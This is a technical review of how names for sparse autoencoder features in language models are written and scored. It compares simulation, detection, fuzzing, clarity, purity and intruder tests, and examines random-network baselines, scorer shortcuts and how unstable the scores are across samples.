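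Describing the whole activation vector is useful when a feature's name would leave out the context. A feature named after the word "wait" does little to explain why a model paused in a particular solution, but a description of the whole vector might. Because a description of one input can't show what else would activate a feature, it doesn't replace a name for monitoring or for comparing texts. A plausible description may also just repeat what is obvious from the text. He and colleagues used Activation Oracles to name features in Gemma-2-9B. Texts written from the oracles' answers activated the features about as reliably as texts written from Neuronpedia's default names, and only about half as reliably as texts written from their own explainer's names.

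### Writing one candidate at each level

None of these methods ensures that a researcher considers all three levels. Paulo and colleagues tell their explainer not to list possible interpretations. Han and colleagues' agent starts with four candidates, but all four could be conceptual.

A simple remedy is to ask the explainer for a lexical, a syntactic and a conceptual name in three separate requests, using both strong and weaker examples. If a feature seems to depend on a word and its context, a combined name can be a fourth candidate. For two of the features that Han and colleagues studied, the candidates might look like this:

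| | Feature on "terrestrial" | Feature on locks in code |
|---|---|---|
| **Lexical** | the string "terrestrial" | the string "lock" |
| **Syntactic** | an adjective before a noun | a command or name in program code |
| **Conceptual** | life on land | keeping parallel processes from interfering |

Researchers should draft all the candidate names before scoring any of them. A researcher who drafts one name and then improves its score can end up with a polished name at the wrong level. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent once tried 45 rephrasings of a name to gain 2 percent, without investigating the feature further, and its names came to resemble Delphi's because the scoring rewarded that style. Having three candidates also makes it easier to see which texts to try next. For example, "mutex" separates the lexical name for the lock feature from the conceptual one, and a passage about forest animals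 that never uses the word "terrestrial" does the same for the other feature.

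## What each scoring method rewards

To choose between candidate names for a feature, researchers usually give each name to a second language model, the scorer, which judges which texts the name fits. A program then compares these judgments with the texts on which the feature fires. Scoring methods differ in the texts they use and in how they count mistakes, so a name can score well under one method and badly under another.

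A name can be wrong in two ways. It can miss texts on which the feature fires, which lowers its recall, or it can fit texts on which the feature stays silent, which lowers its precision. If $A$ is the set of activating texts and $N$ is the set of texts that fit the name,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap N|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap N|}{|N|}$$

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) explains that some papers swap these two terms because they treat the feature as a detector for the concept instead of treating the name as a prediction about the feature. The paper also reviews 19 studies and shows that almost every published score depends only on how strongly the feature fires on each input and how well each input fits the name. These scores therefore don't take into account why an input fits.

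### Three names for an invented feature

An invented example makes the scores easier to compare. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 texts, nearly all of which mention the color of someone's clothes. Three candidate names fit the texts as follows:

| Name | Activating texts that fit | Other texts that fit | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'red'" | 40 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
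| "colors of clothing" | 95 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| "visual appearance" | 100 | 900 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The second name is the best. The first misses most of the texts that activate the feature, and nine out of ten texts that fit the third don't activate it. The F1 score, which combines recall and precision, is 0.57 for the first name, 0.93 for the second and 0.18 for the third.

To keep the arithmetic simple, the calculations treat all 100 activations as equally strong, except where they use only the strongest activating texts. They also assume that the scorer makes no mistakes and that the ten extra texts for "colors of clothing" are among the 900 for "visual appearance". Unless stated otherwise, later figures for these three names are calculated from the table.

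### Simulation

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023 to score names for individual neurons in GPT-2 XL. The scorer reads a name and a text and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted strengths $s_i$ and the true strengths $a_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

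where $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the true strengths, and 0 means that they are unrelated. With one prediction per text and all 10,000 texts, the invented names score 0.63, 0.93 and 0.30. Correlation therefore penalizes both kinds of mistake, at least when the texts are a fair sample.

Researchers usually test a name on only a few texts, because predicting a strength for every token takes a lot of compute. Typically, half of the texts come from the strongest activations and half are chosen at random. If half of the texts activate the invented feature and the rest are random texts that don't, the scores become 0.50, 0.95 and 0.91. "Visual appearance" now does almost as well as the correct name, because it wrongly fits only 9 percent of the texts that don't activate the feature, and few of those wrong matches appear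 in the sample.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gave an early warning that simulation scoring can reward a name that is too broad. Its example is a hypothetical neuron that fires only on "2000" but is named "years 2000 and 2001". Simulation used five strongly activating texts and five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5 percent, so the wrong name almost always gets a perfect score.

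They then tested 300 real neurons whose names had simulation scores of at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6 percent. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each name and write a sentence around each one. To measure recall, they searched a corpus for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fit the name. Average precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. Even within this group, names with higher simulation scores did not have higher F1 scores.

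The recall figure may be somewhat harsh, since Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, however weak. Their method also represents a name as a list of strings, which works well for "years between 2000 and 2003" but poorly for "a change of plan".

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, warned that the problem of overly broad names scoring well would grow with larger dictionaries. They describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The name "stop" gets a high simulation score because it fits all the activating examples and few of the random ones. The rarer the feature, the less likely random texts are to show that its name is too broad.

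### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues introduced two cheaper methods along with their naming pipeline. Simulation costs at least five times as much as either. In detection, the scorer reads a whole passage and answers yes or no: does this text fit the name? The score is the balanced accuracy of the answers:

$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating texts accepted}}{\text{all activating texts}} + \frac{\text{other texts rejected}}{\text{all other texts}}\right)$$

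Guessing gives 0.5. With a perfect scorer, the first fraction is the name's recall. The second depends on which non-activating texts, or negatives, the researcher chooses. The invented names show how much the choice of texts matters:

| Texts used for detection | "the word 'red'" | "colors of clothing" | "visual appearance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activating texts, random negatives | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
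| All activating texts, half of negatives are near misses | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Strongest activating texts only, random negatives | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

In the first row, "visual appearance" scores almost as high as the correct name despite having a precision of 0.10. In the second, half of the negatives come from the 900 texts that fit "visual appearance" without activating the feature, and the other half fit none of the names. The scorer wrongly accepts half of the negatives under the broad name, which lowers that name's score to 0.75. In the third row, 90 percent of the strongest examples contain "red" and the other two names fit all of them, so the narrow name's score rises to 0.95, equal to the broad name's.

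Broad names lose even less of their detection score when the feature is rare. Suppose a feature fires on one text in a thousand, and a name fits all of those texts and an equal number of others. The name's precision is only 0.5, but its detection score with random negatives is 0.9995. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features are even rarer, firing on less than 0.1 percent of texts.

Fuzzing also uses balanced accuracy, but some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the name. In activating passages, the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature fires. Boggust and colleagues copy the same pattern of marks onto the random passages, so the scorer can't tell the two kinds of passage apart by the number of marks.

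Fuzzing resembles simulation more than detection does because it is about individual tokens. Across 800 names that Paulo and colleagues scored, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Fuzzing also agreed best with people's ratings of how well names described the activations (0.69, versus 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection).

This difference affects how names at different levels of abstraction score. One feature in the study fires on "is" in phrases such as "this is needed because". Its syntactic name begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The name scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The scorer could identify a marked "is" as a linking verb, but almost every English passage has a linking verb, so the name was little help in picking out the passages where the feature fires.

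A name about verbs and other words that indicate movement or progression had the opposite result. It scored 0.74 on a passage-level method that compares the name's embedding with the text's, but only 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating passages mentioned motion, but the scorer predicted the wrong words within them. Names for words and grammatical patterns therefore tend to do better when the scorer sees marked tokens, while names for topics tend to do better on whole passages.

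When a feature fires on a word only in a certain context, comparing a name's fuzzing and detection scores can reveal that the name omits the context. If a feature fires on "the" only in mathematical text, the name "the word 'the'" should do well on fuzzing, because the scorer will accept every marked "the" and reject most of the other marked words. The name should score only about 0.5 on detection, because nearly every passage contains "the". But if the word is rare, random passages hardly ever contain it, so neither score reveals that the context is missing.

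### Clarity, responsiveness and purity

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use three measures of how well a name matches a feature's activity, along with a fourth that involves steering. The first, clarity, reverses the usual procedure. A language model writes texts to fit the name, and the researchers check whether these activate the feature more strongly than random texts do:

$$G = |2P - 1|$$

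Here $P$ is the probability that a randomly chosen written text activates the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen ordinary one, counting a tie as half. If the two groups activate the feature equally, $P$ is 0.5 and clarity is 0. If every written text activates it more strongly than every ordinary one, clarity is 1. The formula uses an absolute value because some neurons represent a concept by a negative activation.

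Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural texts. The scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the named concept (not at all, partly or clearly), and the formula compares the activations of the "clearly" and "not at all" groups. This leaves out many borderline cases. When GPT-4o rated texts for Puri and colleagues, it judged about 25,000 to be partial matches and about 20,000 to be clear ones. Some of the partial matches could have helped show whether a name was slightly too broad.

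Purity uses the same ratings to check whether the texts that activate the feature most strongly fit the name. It is the average precision over all possible activation thresholds:

$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

At threshold $j$, $p_j$ is the share of texts above the threshold that fit the name, and $r_j$ is the share of all fitting texts that are above it. Here, $p_j$ is "precision" in the other sense of the word. A low $p_j$ means the feature fires strongly on texts the name leaves out, which is a failure of recall in this report's terms.

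The table shows how the invented names score on all three measures. To calculate clarity, we assume that texts written from a name activate the feature as often as natural texts that fit the name. The mixed sample is half activating texts and half other texts chosen at random.

| Measure | "the word 'red'" | "colors of clothing" | "visual appearance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
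| Responsiveness, all 10,000 texts | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Responsiveness, mixed sample | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Purity, all 10,000 texts | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Purity, mixed sample | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Clarity is close to the name's precision, so it favors the narrowest name. It can't show that the name "the word 'red'" misses 60 texts that activate the feature, because the model is asked to write only texts that fit the name.

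The results for responsiveness help explain an apparent disagreement in the literature. Boggust and colleagues write that responsiveness and purity penalize names that are too narrow, while Oikarinen and colleagues found that the formula behind responsiveness favors such names. Both are right, but for different samples. Boggust and colleagues scored every name on 50 activating texts and 50 random ones, like the mixed sample in the table, while Oikarinen and colleagues used inputs in their natural proportions. Puri and colleagues' sampling lies between the two, with 50 of the most strongly activating texts and 450 from the lower ranges of activation.

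Clarity is especially useful for large dictionaries. When Puri and colleagues compared Gemma dictionaries, average clarity was 0.57 with about 16,000 features and 0.46 with about 65,000, while purity fell only from 0.69 to 0.66. Clarity also fell, from 0.59 to 0.45, for Boggust and colleagues' free-text names for two dictionaries of these sizes, while detection barely changed (0.86 and 0.85). Paulo and colleagues, who used methods such as detection and fuzzing, found higher scores for larger dictionaries.

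Clarity scoring penalizes a name that is too broad for a narrow feature, but detection scoring with random negatives hardly does. Whether larger dictionaries seem "more interpretable" may therefore depend on which score the researchers chose.

### "Under someone's belt"

Puri and colleagues illustrate their measures with four features whose names fail in different ways:

| Case | Low scores |
|---|---|
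| The feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its name is just "belt" | Clarity |
| The feature fires strongly on "each" but also on many unrelated words | Clarity and purity |
| The name describes the feature's main concept, but the feature also responds to other things | Purity |
| The name is too broad | Responsiveness and purity |

The first case resembles the "don't stop" example. The strongly activating texts all contain "belt", and few other texts do, so "belt" scores well on responsiveness and purity. But a language model asked to write about belts will probably mention leather belts and seat belts, which don't activate the feature. Puri and colleagues found a group of features in a sparse autoencoder with this combination of low clarity and moderate to high scores on the other two measures. Their names were close to the right concept but not precise enough to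 produce activating texts.

Purity is more informative in the third case. Texts written about the main concept activate the feature, so it can still score well on clarity. The mismatch shows up only in natural texts, some of which activate the feature strongly without fitting the name. A researcher who saw only the clarity score would have no reason to look for the feature's other meanings.

Puri and colleagues also checked whether simulation could replace the other measures. They took published names for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the 10 percent with the best simulation scores to the whole sample. The top group scored only slightly better on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

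They attribute this to the explainer having learned from descriptions chosen for their high simulation scores, which they think encouraged clarity at the expense of the other two measures. This could happen with the invented feature, where "the word 'red'" fits 90 percent of the strongest examples but only 40 percent of all activating texts. A score based on the strongest examples would reward that name despite its missing most of the weaker activations. The names Puri and colleagues wrote for the same neurons scored slightly lower on clarity but much higher on responsiveness and purity.

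The finding concerns individual neurons, which tend to have more unrelated meanings than the features of a sparse autoencoder. Simulation may do less harm when a feature has only one meaning. Even then, a high simulation score doesn't show that the name is narrow enough, as the "stop" example demonstrates.

### When scores can detect the wrong level

These measures are directly sensitive to breadth, because a broader or narrower name fits a different number of texts. They are sensitive to level only when names at different levels fit different texts. Suppose a fourth name for the invented feature, "a color word that describes a garment", fits the same 105 texts as "colors of clothing". The new name describes the feature by a kind of word and its grammatical role, while "colors of clothing" describes it by meaning. The two names have the same recall and precision, and get identical scores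 from detection, simulation, responsiveness and purity on these texts.

To separate them, a researcher needs a text such as "her scarf matched the tomatoes", which implies a color without naming one. If one of the 100 activating texts were like this, the fourth name would lose only 0.005 on detection. That is too little to notice, since a different sample of texts or a few scorer mistakes could easily change the score by more.

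Clarity has an advantage here because its texts don't have to come from a corpus. Puri and colleagues tell the model writing the texts that it need not state the concept explicitly, and ask it to express the concept in different ways. For the "belt" feature, a model given the conceptual name "experience already gained" might write "she has run six marathons". If the feature doesn't activate on such sentences, clarity falls, which is evidence for a lexical name such as "the phrase 'under one's belt'". But if the model uses the familiar phrase in every text, the conceptual name gets a high score too. A high clarity score alone doesn't show whether the texts varied the wording, so it's worth reading them.

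A name at the wrong level often leads to both kinds of mistake, as "the word 'lock'" does for the feature that fires on locks in program code. A score that penalizes only one kind can therefore leave out half the evidence against such a name.

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests to find scores with this weakness. They started with the correct labels for a neuron's concept, then either deleted half of the positive labels at random or added an equal number of false ones. A sound score should fall in both cases. Deleting labels lowered balanced accuracy for 99 percent of the units they tested, but adding false ones lowered it noticeably for only 54 percent. The score from the formula behind clarity and responsiveness fell for 53 percent of units when labels were deleted and for almost 100 percent when false ones were added.

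F1 and correlation passed both tests as long as the inputs were sampled at random. When half of the inputs came from the strongest activations, the correlation score often didn't fall after the researchers added false labels. Correlation also became worse at picking out the correct names of neurons whose function was already known. On a scale from about 0 to 1, its score for this task fell from 0.88, the best of any method, to 0.66.

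These tests only made concepts narrower or broader, so passing them shows that a score handles breadth well, but not that it can be used to choose between two levels. Ordinary sampling also requires many texts when a feature is rare. If a feature fires on one text in a thousand, the scorer would have to judge about 100,000 texts to get 100 activating examples. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest reducing this work by estimating precision from texts written to fit the name and recall from natural texts, then combining the two into an F1 score. Huang and colleagues had already used this method.

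A few methods favor one level of abstraction by design. Gao and colleagues wanted to measure precision without paying for GPT-4 to judge huge numbers of texts, so they used a program that describes each feature by token patterns. The program finds the shortest run of tokens that still activates the feature at at least half its original strength, then tests which of those tokens can be replaced without losing the activation and turns them into wildcards. These patterns can express "'stop' after 'don't'" but not "reconsidering a plan".

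A dictionary with many conceptual features would therefore do badly on this measure even if all its features were easy to understand. Gao and colleagues found that allowing more active features made token patterns less accurate but, up to a point, improved detection of known properties such as sentiment. The token-pattern scores may have fallen partly because the features were less lexical, not because they were harder to interpret.

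The format of a name can have a similar effect. For one of the Gemma dictionaries, Boggust and colleagues found that names in their formal language nearly matched free text on clarity (0.57 against 0.59) but scored much lower on purity (0.58 against 0.77). The name that is too narrow in the invented example shows the same pattern. The scorer's unfamiliarity with the formal language could also explain part of the difference.

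### Spotting the odd one out

A low score can mean that the name is bad or that the feature has no clear pattern to name. To tell these apart, Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, leave out the name. They show a judge five short excerpts, four of which activate the feature. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The judge has to find it, and the score is the share of correct answers:

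$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{intruders correctly identified}}{\text{sets of five shown}}$$

Random guessing finds the intruder 20 percent of the time. Each excerpt has marked tokens, as in fuzzing. The marks show where the feature fires in the four activating excerpts, and they fall on a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. All four activating excerpts come from the same tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths, so the researchers can score strong and weak activations separately.

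Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features from SmolLM2, a small open model, and found the intruder 64 percent of the time overall and 78 percent of the time with the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80 percent, and only one in seven scored below 30 percent. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human ones, so a language model can probably do most of the judging.

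The researchers also tried a version that needs less compute, using a small embedding model to measure whether activating excerpts resemble one another more than they resemble other text. Its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.42 before they trained the embedding model for the task and at 0.78 afterward.

The method does not assume that every meaningful feature can be described briefly in words. A person might see at once that four excerpts belong together without being able to say why. If judges easily find the intruder but the name scores poorly on detection, the researcher should look for a better name. If both scores are low, rewording the name is unlikely to help.

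A judge can spot the intruder without knowing the right level of abstraction. If four excerpts describe red coats and the fifth is about tax law, a judge could find the fifth by looking for the word "red", for a color before a noun or for the subject of clothing. The task seems to depend heavily on the marked tokens. When a language model was the judge, intruder scores correlated more closely with fuzzing scores (0.78) than with detection scores (0.56), so features with an obvious trigger word may have an advantage.

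In a variation, all five excerpts activated the same feature, but one did so at a different strength from the rest. When four excerpts were from the strongest tenth and one was from the weakest, a language model found the odd one 51 percent of the time. With four weak excerpts and one strong one, it succeeded only about 13 percent of the time, worse than guessing. Perhaps the strong excerpt looked like the clearest example of the pattern, so the model chose one of the weak ones instead.

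If strong and weak activations had the same meaning, the model should have been right about 20 percent of the time in both cases. So for many features, a name based on the strongest examples may be at the wrong level of abstraction for the weaker ones, or just too narrow. The odd-one-out score can't show which.

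## When a high score says nothing about the level

A high score shows that a scorer could use a name to sort one set of texts. Researchers often go further and conclude that the feature stands for an idea the model has learned, and that the name describes that idea. They can test this conclusion by removing something that should matter, such as the model's training or the name itself, and seeing whether the score falls.

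### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap and colleagues trained dictionaries on Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. One version was the model before training. For two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, but one of these kept the trained token vectors. As a control, they ran the trained model but replaced each token's vector with a new random one, so a token such as "papers" had a different vector each time it appeared.

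They then named 100 random features from each dictionary and scored the names, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random scores were further apart in the smallest model, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer networks. The scores seem least useful for detecting training in the larger models, which matter most in practice.

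A random network can have nameable features because it still treats each token consistently. Suppose an activation is a sum of feature directions $d_i$ with strengths $z_i$. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$W\Big(\sum_i z_i\, d_i\Big) = \sum_i z_i\,(W d_i).$$

The strengths stay the same when the directions change, so a sparse autoencoder can still find a direction that is active only when the token is "papers". Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In Heap and colleagues' experiments with artificial data, these steps left the sparse structure largely intact and may have strengthened it, though the researchers leave open which effect explains their main result. The control lacks this structure because no direction consistently corresponds to "papers".

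It is easy to find a high-scoring name for a feature that activates only on the word "papers". In fuzzing, the marked token is "papers" in every activating passage and some other word in nearly every random one, so the name "the word 'papers'" separates the two groups almost perfectly, whether or not the network has learned anything. The conceptual name "written documents" can score nearly as well, because it fits most marked uses of "papers" and few randomly marked words.

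The explainer did in fact write names of this kind for random networks. These features come from a sample that Heap and colleagues published:

| Token on which the feature fires | Automatic name, shortened | Among the strongest examples |
|---|---|---|
| "papers" | the word "papers", often for written documents | abrasive papers |
| "tasks" | tasks, responsibilities or jobs | the tasks of mitochondria |
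| "trainers" | people who train others, units of measurement, abbreviations | Asics trainers, which are shoes |
| "Stark" | people or entities with authority over something | Starkville and Tony Stark |

A lexical name would be better in all four cases. The name for "Stark" is the most misleading, because it attributes an idea of authority to a network that has never learned what any word means.

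Token-distribution entropy better separated the trained models from their random versions. It rose with depth only in the trained models and was mostly low in the random versions. The control had high entropy, but its names explained little, so high entropy alone isn't a good sign either.

Plotting entropy against score for individual features is more informative. In the random versions of the largest model, features that fired on more kinds of token generally had worse scores. The trend was weaker in the trained model, which also had some features with both high entropy and high scores. Those features are the best candidates for conceptual names. Heap and colleagues object only to treating a high average score as proof that a dictionary captures what a model has learned.

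### Dictionaries with frozen parts

A related experiment kept the trained language model and interfered with the dictionary instead. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts held at random values:

- With a frozen decoder, every feature keeps its random starting direction.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, a direction can move, but its cosine similarity to the starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above.
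- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine when a feature fires stay random. Training can adjust only the firing threshold and the decoder.

GPT-4o-mini named 200 features from each dictionary, then used each name to classify 100 passages, half of which activated the feature. It was right 90 percent of the time for an ordinary dictionary and 88 percent for one with a soft-frozen decoder.

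The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

$$0.8\,u + 0.6\,v,$$

where $u$ is the random start and $v$ is any direction perpendicular to it. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random start is nearly perpendicular to any given feature of the model, so training can still bring the direction to a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. For comparison, Leask and colleagues' cutoff for treating two Gemma features as similar was 0.4. The encoder is also free to learn, and it determines when a feature fires, which is what these names describe.

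The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant baseline for naming, and it did much worse. About 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7, while at least about two-thirds of the ordinary dictionary's features must have done so for their average to be 0.90. Training the encoder evidently makes features easier to name, though 30 percent is still a lot for features whose firing depends on random weights.

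Korznikov and colleagues also report that many of the best-scoring features in their restricted dictionaries look abstract. Examples include expressions about future events and deadlines, terms for measurements and quantities, and words for kindness and other good traits. Features in the random Pythia networks were mostly about single tokens, but Gemma and Llama, the models used here, were fully trained. In a trained model, even a random direction often has a clear pattern among its top texts, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. The Korznikov and Pythia results are compatible if abstraction comes from training the language model and doesn't require a well-trained dictionary.

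However, the evidence that these features are abstract is weak. It comes from a brief look at the top-scoring features, and one described as "words for kindness" might fire only on a short list of adjectives. Half of the test passages were random, which favors broad names. Measuring the features' entropy would at least show which ones respond to a single token. Sentences that express kindness without the usual adjectives would test the rest.

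The claim that the restricted dictionaries "match" ordinary ones is slightly overstated. Across three training runs, ordinary dictionaries were significantly better at detecting known concepts in 21 of 30 comparisons and at editing facts in 20 of 30. The naming scores come from a single run.

### Scoring without reading the name

The texts used for scoring can also reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 Small. Each run has 20 activating passages and five others. The activating passages are 17 tokens long and centered on the token where the feature fires most strongly, so the peak is the ninth token in 91.3 percent of them. That token nearly always has a mark. In the other passages, a program places the marks and almost never marks the ninth token.

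Chen therefore tried a rule that ignores the name and accepts any passage with a mark on its ninth token. A second rule uses only the number of marks, because the non-activating passages have more of them (3.6 on average, compared with 1.9). The table compares the balanced accuracy of these rules with that of the language models that had read the names:

| Runs | Rule | Rule's score | Language models' score |
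|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | center token | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 | number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2, other passages marked at random positions | center token | 0.880 | 0.838 |
| Gemma, newer runs | number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |

The third row is there because Neuronpedia didn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the pipeline's code and infer which version had produced them. If the inference is wrong, the marks on the non-activating passages could be in other positions. With random positions, the center rule still has the higher average, but it beats the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. The result for the rule that counts marks is safer evidence because it doesn't depend on their positions. The Gemma row covers only 27 runs on 12 features.

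The problem also affects the current version of Delphi, which no longer centers passages by default but marks one fixed position in every non-activating passage. A rule that accepts passages with no mark at that position scores 0.978.

Chen gives a limit on how well any rule of this kind can do. Let $D$ be the largest difference between how often a set of mark patterns occurs in activating passages and how often it occurs in the others. A rule that uses only the marks has a balanced accuracy of at most

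$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + D).$$

If 96 percent of activating passages and none of the others had a mark in the center, a rule that used only the marks could score 0.98. If both groups had the same distribution of marks, $D$ would be zero and every such rule would score 0.5. Boggust and colleagues copy marks from activating passages onto random ones, which should make the two distributions nearly the same. Chen derives a similar remedy but did not test it.

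A rule that ignores the name gives "the word 'tasks'" and "jobs and responsibilities" the same score. If a scorer relied even partly on the marks, the scores of names at different levels would differ less. It is unclear whether real scorers rely on the marks. Only 16 passages per scorer had a misleading center token, and the language models judged most of them correctly. But the models did somewhat better on features where counting marks also worked well, so they may have used that cue.

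A scorer can learn shortcuts that don't depend on a feature's name. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages to predict where features fire. For features it had not seen, its predictions had a correlation of 0.526 with the true activations when it was given the features' names. The same kind of model trained without names reached 0.438, or 83 percent of that.

Chen tested whether a scorer uses the names by cutting new passages from ordinary web text, so that the peak could fall anywhere, and giving some features the names of others. A commercial model called Jev had a simulation score of 0.331 with the right names and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. Both models were clearly using the names, although their scores were lower than those from Neuronpedia's passages.

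No one has shown that the shortcut changes which features look best. Jev ranked 49 features similarly on the old and new passages, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen recommends publishing the scorer's score alongside that of the best rule that doesn't use the name, so readers can see how much the name adds.

### Another sample, another score

Even a careful scorer may give a different result when the examples change. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured this for dictionaries of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 features in each experiment. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time: the corpus, the draw of examples, the explainer or the wording of the name. For each draw, they randomly picked ten of a feature's 100 strongest examples, then wrote and scored a new name.

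They summarize the results with the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where the first variance is between features and the second is between repeated scores of the same feature. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and a value near zero means that the scores reveal almost nothing stable about individual features. Each cell gives the value for Pythia and then for Apertus:

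| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the name | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a name changed the scores little, except in fuzzing, but drawing new examples changed them a lot. The draw of examples accounted for 59 percent of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, while the type of sparse autoencoder accounted for less than 7 percent. For detection on Apertus, the corpus accounted for 50 percent and the type of autoencoder for 11 percent. A published difference in scores between two types of autoencoder could therefore be due to the text sampled.

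Average scores don't show this because the changes in individual features' scores cancel out. For every score except fuzzing, the ten best features in one draw and the ten best in another had about as many features in common as two random sets of ten would. With 250 features, that is less than one on average.

Some of the instability may be less serious than it looks. A feature for program code should score differently on Wikipedia, though scores disagreed even between two corpora of general web text. The ICC is low whenever features have similar true scores, even if the measurement is fairly good. Van der Ben and colleagues also used only one scorer and one layer of each model.

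Names from different draws looked alike by standard measures of text similarity, even when their scores changed, which is more worrying for someone choosing a name's level. Such measures would probably also rate "the word 'papers'" and "written documents" as close, so they are a poor way to check whether a new draft has moved to another level.

Small samples also make it difficult to choose between names for one feature. Chen compared all 105 names that Neuronpedia had for 49 features, using about ten passages of web text per feature. For roughly 30 percent of the features, the best name on one half of the passages was different from the best name on the other half. Most features had only two names, so guessing would give different names about half the time.

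### The features that do most of the work

An average over random features also gives every feature the same weight, however much it contributes to the model's activations. Zhang and Wang measure this contribution, which they call dominance, as a feature's share of the total strength on each input:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}$$

They average it over many inputs and divide each dictionary's features into four groups, from most to least dominant. The imbalance can be large. In the median dictionary, the ten features that fire most often, out of thousands, supply 7.8 percent of the total strength on an input.

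One way to score a name is to show a language model three texts on which the feature's activation is low, medium and high, and ask it to use the name to put them in order. Guessing gives the right order one time in six. This test is harder than asking whether a feature fires, because the name must also predict how strongly. The name "the word 'the'" doesn't help order three texts that all contain "the", so names that mention context should score higher when context affects the strength. In a trial with 80 artificial features, the correct name always scored higher than one that reversed medium and high activations. With yes-or-no scoring, it scored higher for at most 22 of the features.

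Across more than 600 dictionaries, names for the most dominant quarter of features gave the right order 61.8 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for the rest. The difference was small, and about a third of the dictionaries did not show it. It was statistically significant for five of seven types of sparse autoencoder and largest, at five to six percentage points, for two types that keep only the strongest activations. In the remaining two of the seven types, names for the dominant features did slightly better. The overall difference remained when Zhang and Wang compared features that fire equally often, allowed longer names or used other language models.

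Dominant features were also more likely to have near-duplicates, other features with almost the same direction. In one dictionary for Pythia-160M, a feature that fires on "the" has a similar direction to a feature for possessives such as "whose". The two rarely fire together, but adding either direction to the model's activations had much the same effect on its output. An accurate name for one could be lexical and for the other syntactic, and both names could score well without showing that the features have nearly the same effect on the output.

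### What to ask for beside a score

A random-network baseline requires a second dictionary, trained with the same settings on a network with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their dictionaries in about 12 hours on a single GPU. The useful comparison is between the two dictionaries' full distributions of scores. If a third of the random network's features score as high as the feature in question, its score is no evidence that the model learned anything. A frozen encoder is a good additional baseline because it shows how high random firing patterns in the trained model can score.

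Shuffling names among features shows whether the scorer uses the name, but it is a weak test of level. A name taken from another feature is usually about a different subject, so even a rough description of the right subject will score higher. Comparing names for the same feature at different levels is more informative. If "the word 'tasks'" and "jobs and responsibilities" score the same, the texts used for scoring don't distinguish between the two levels.

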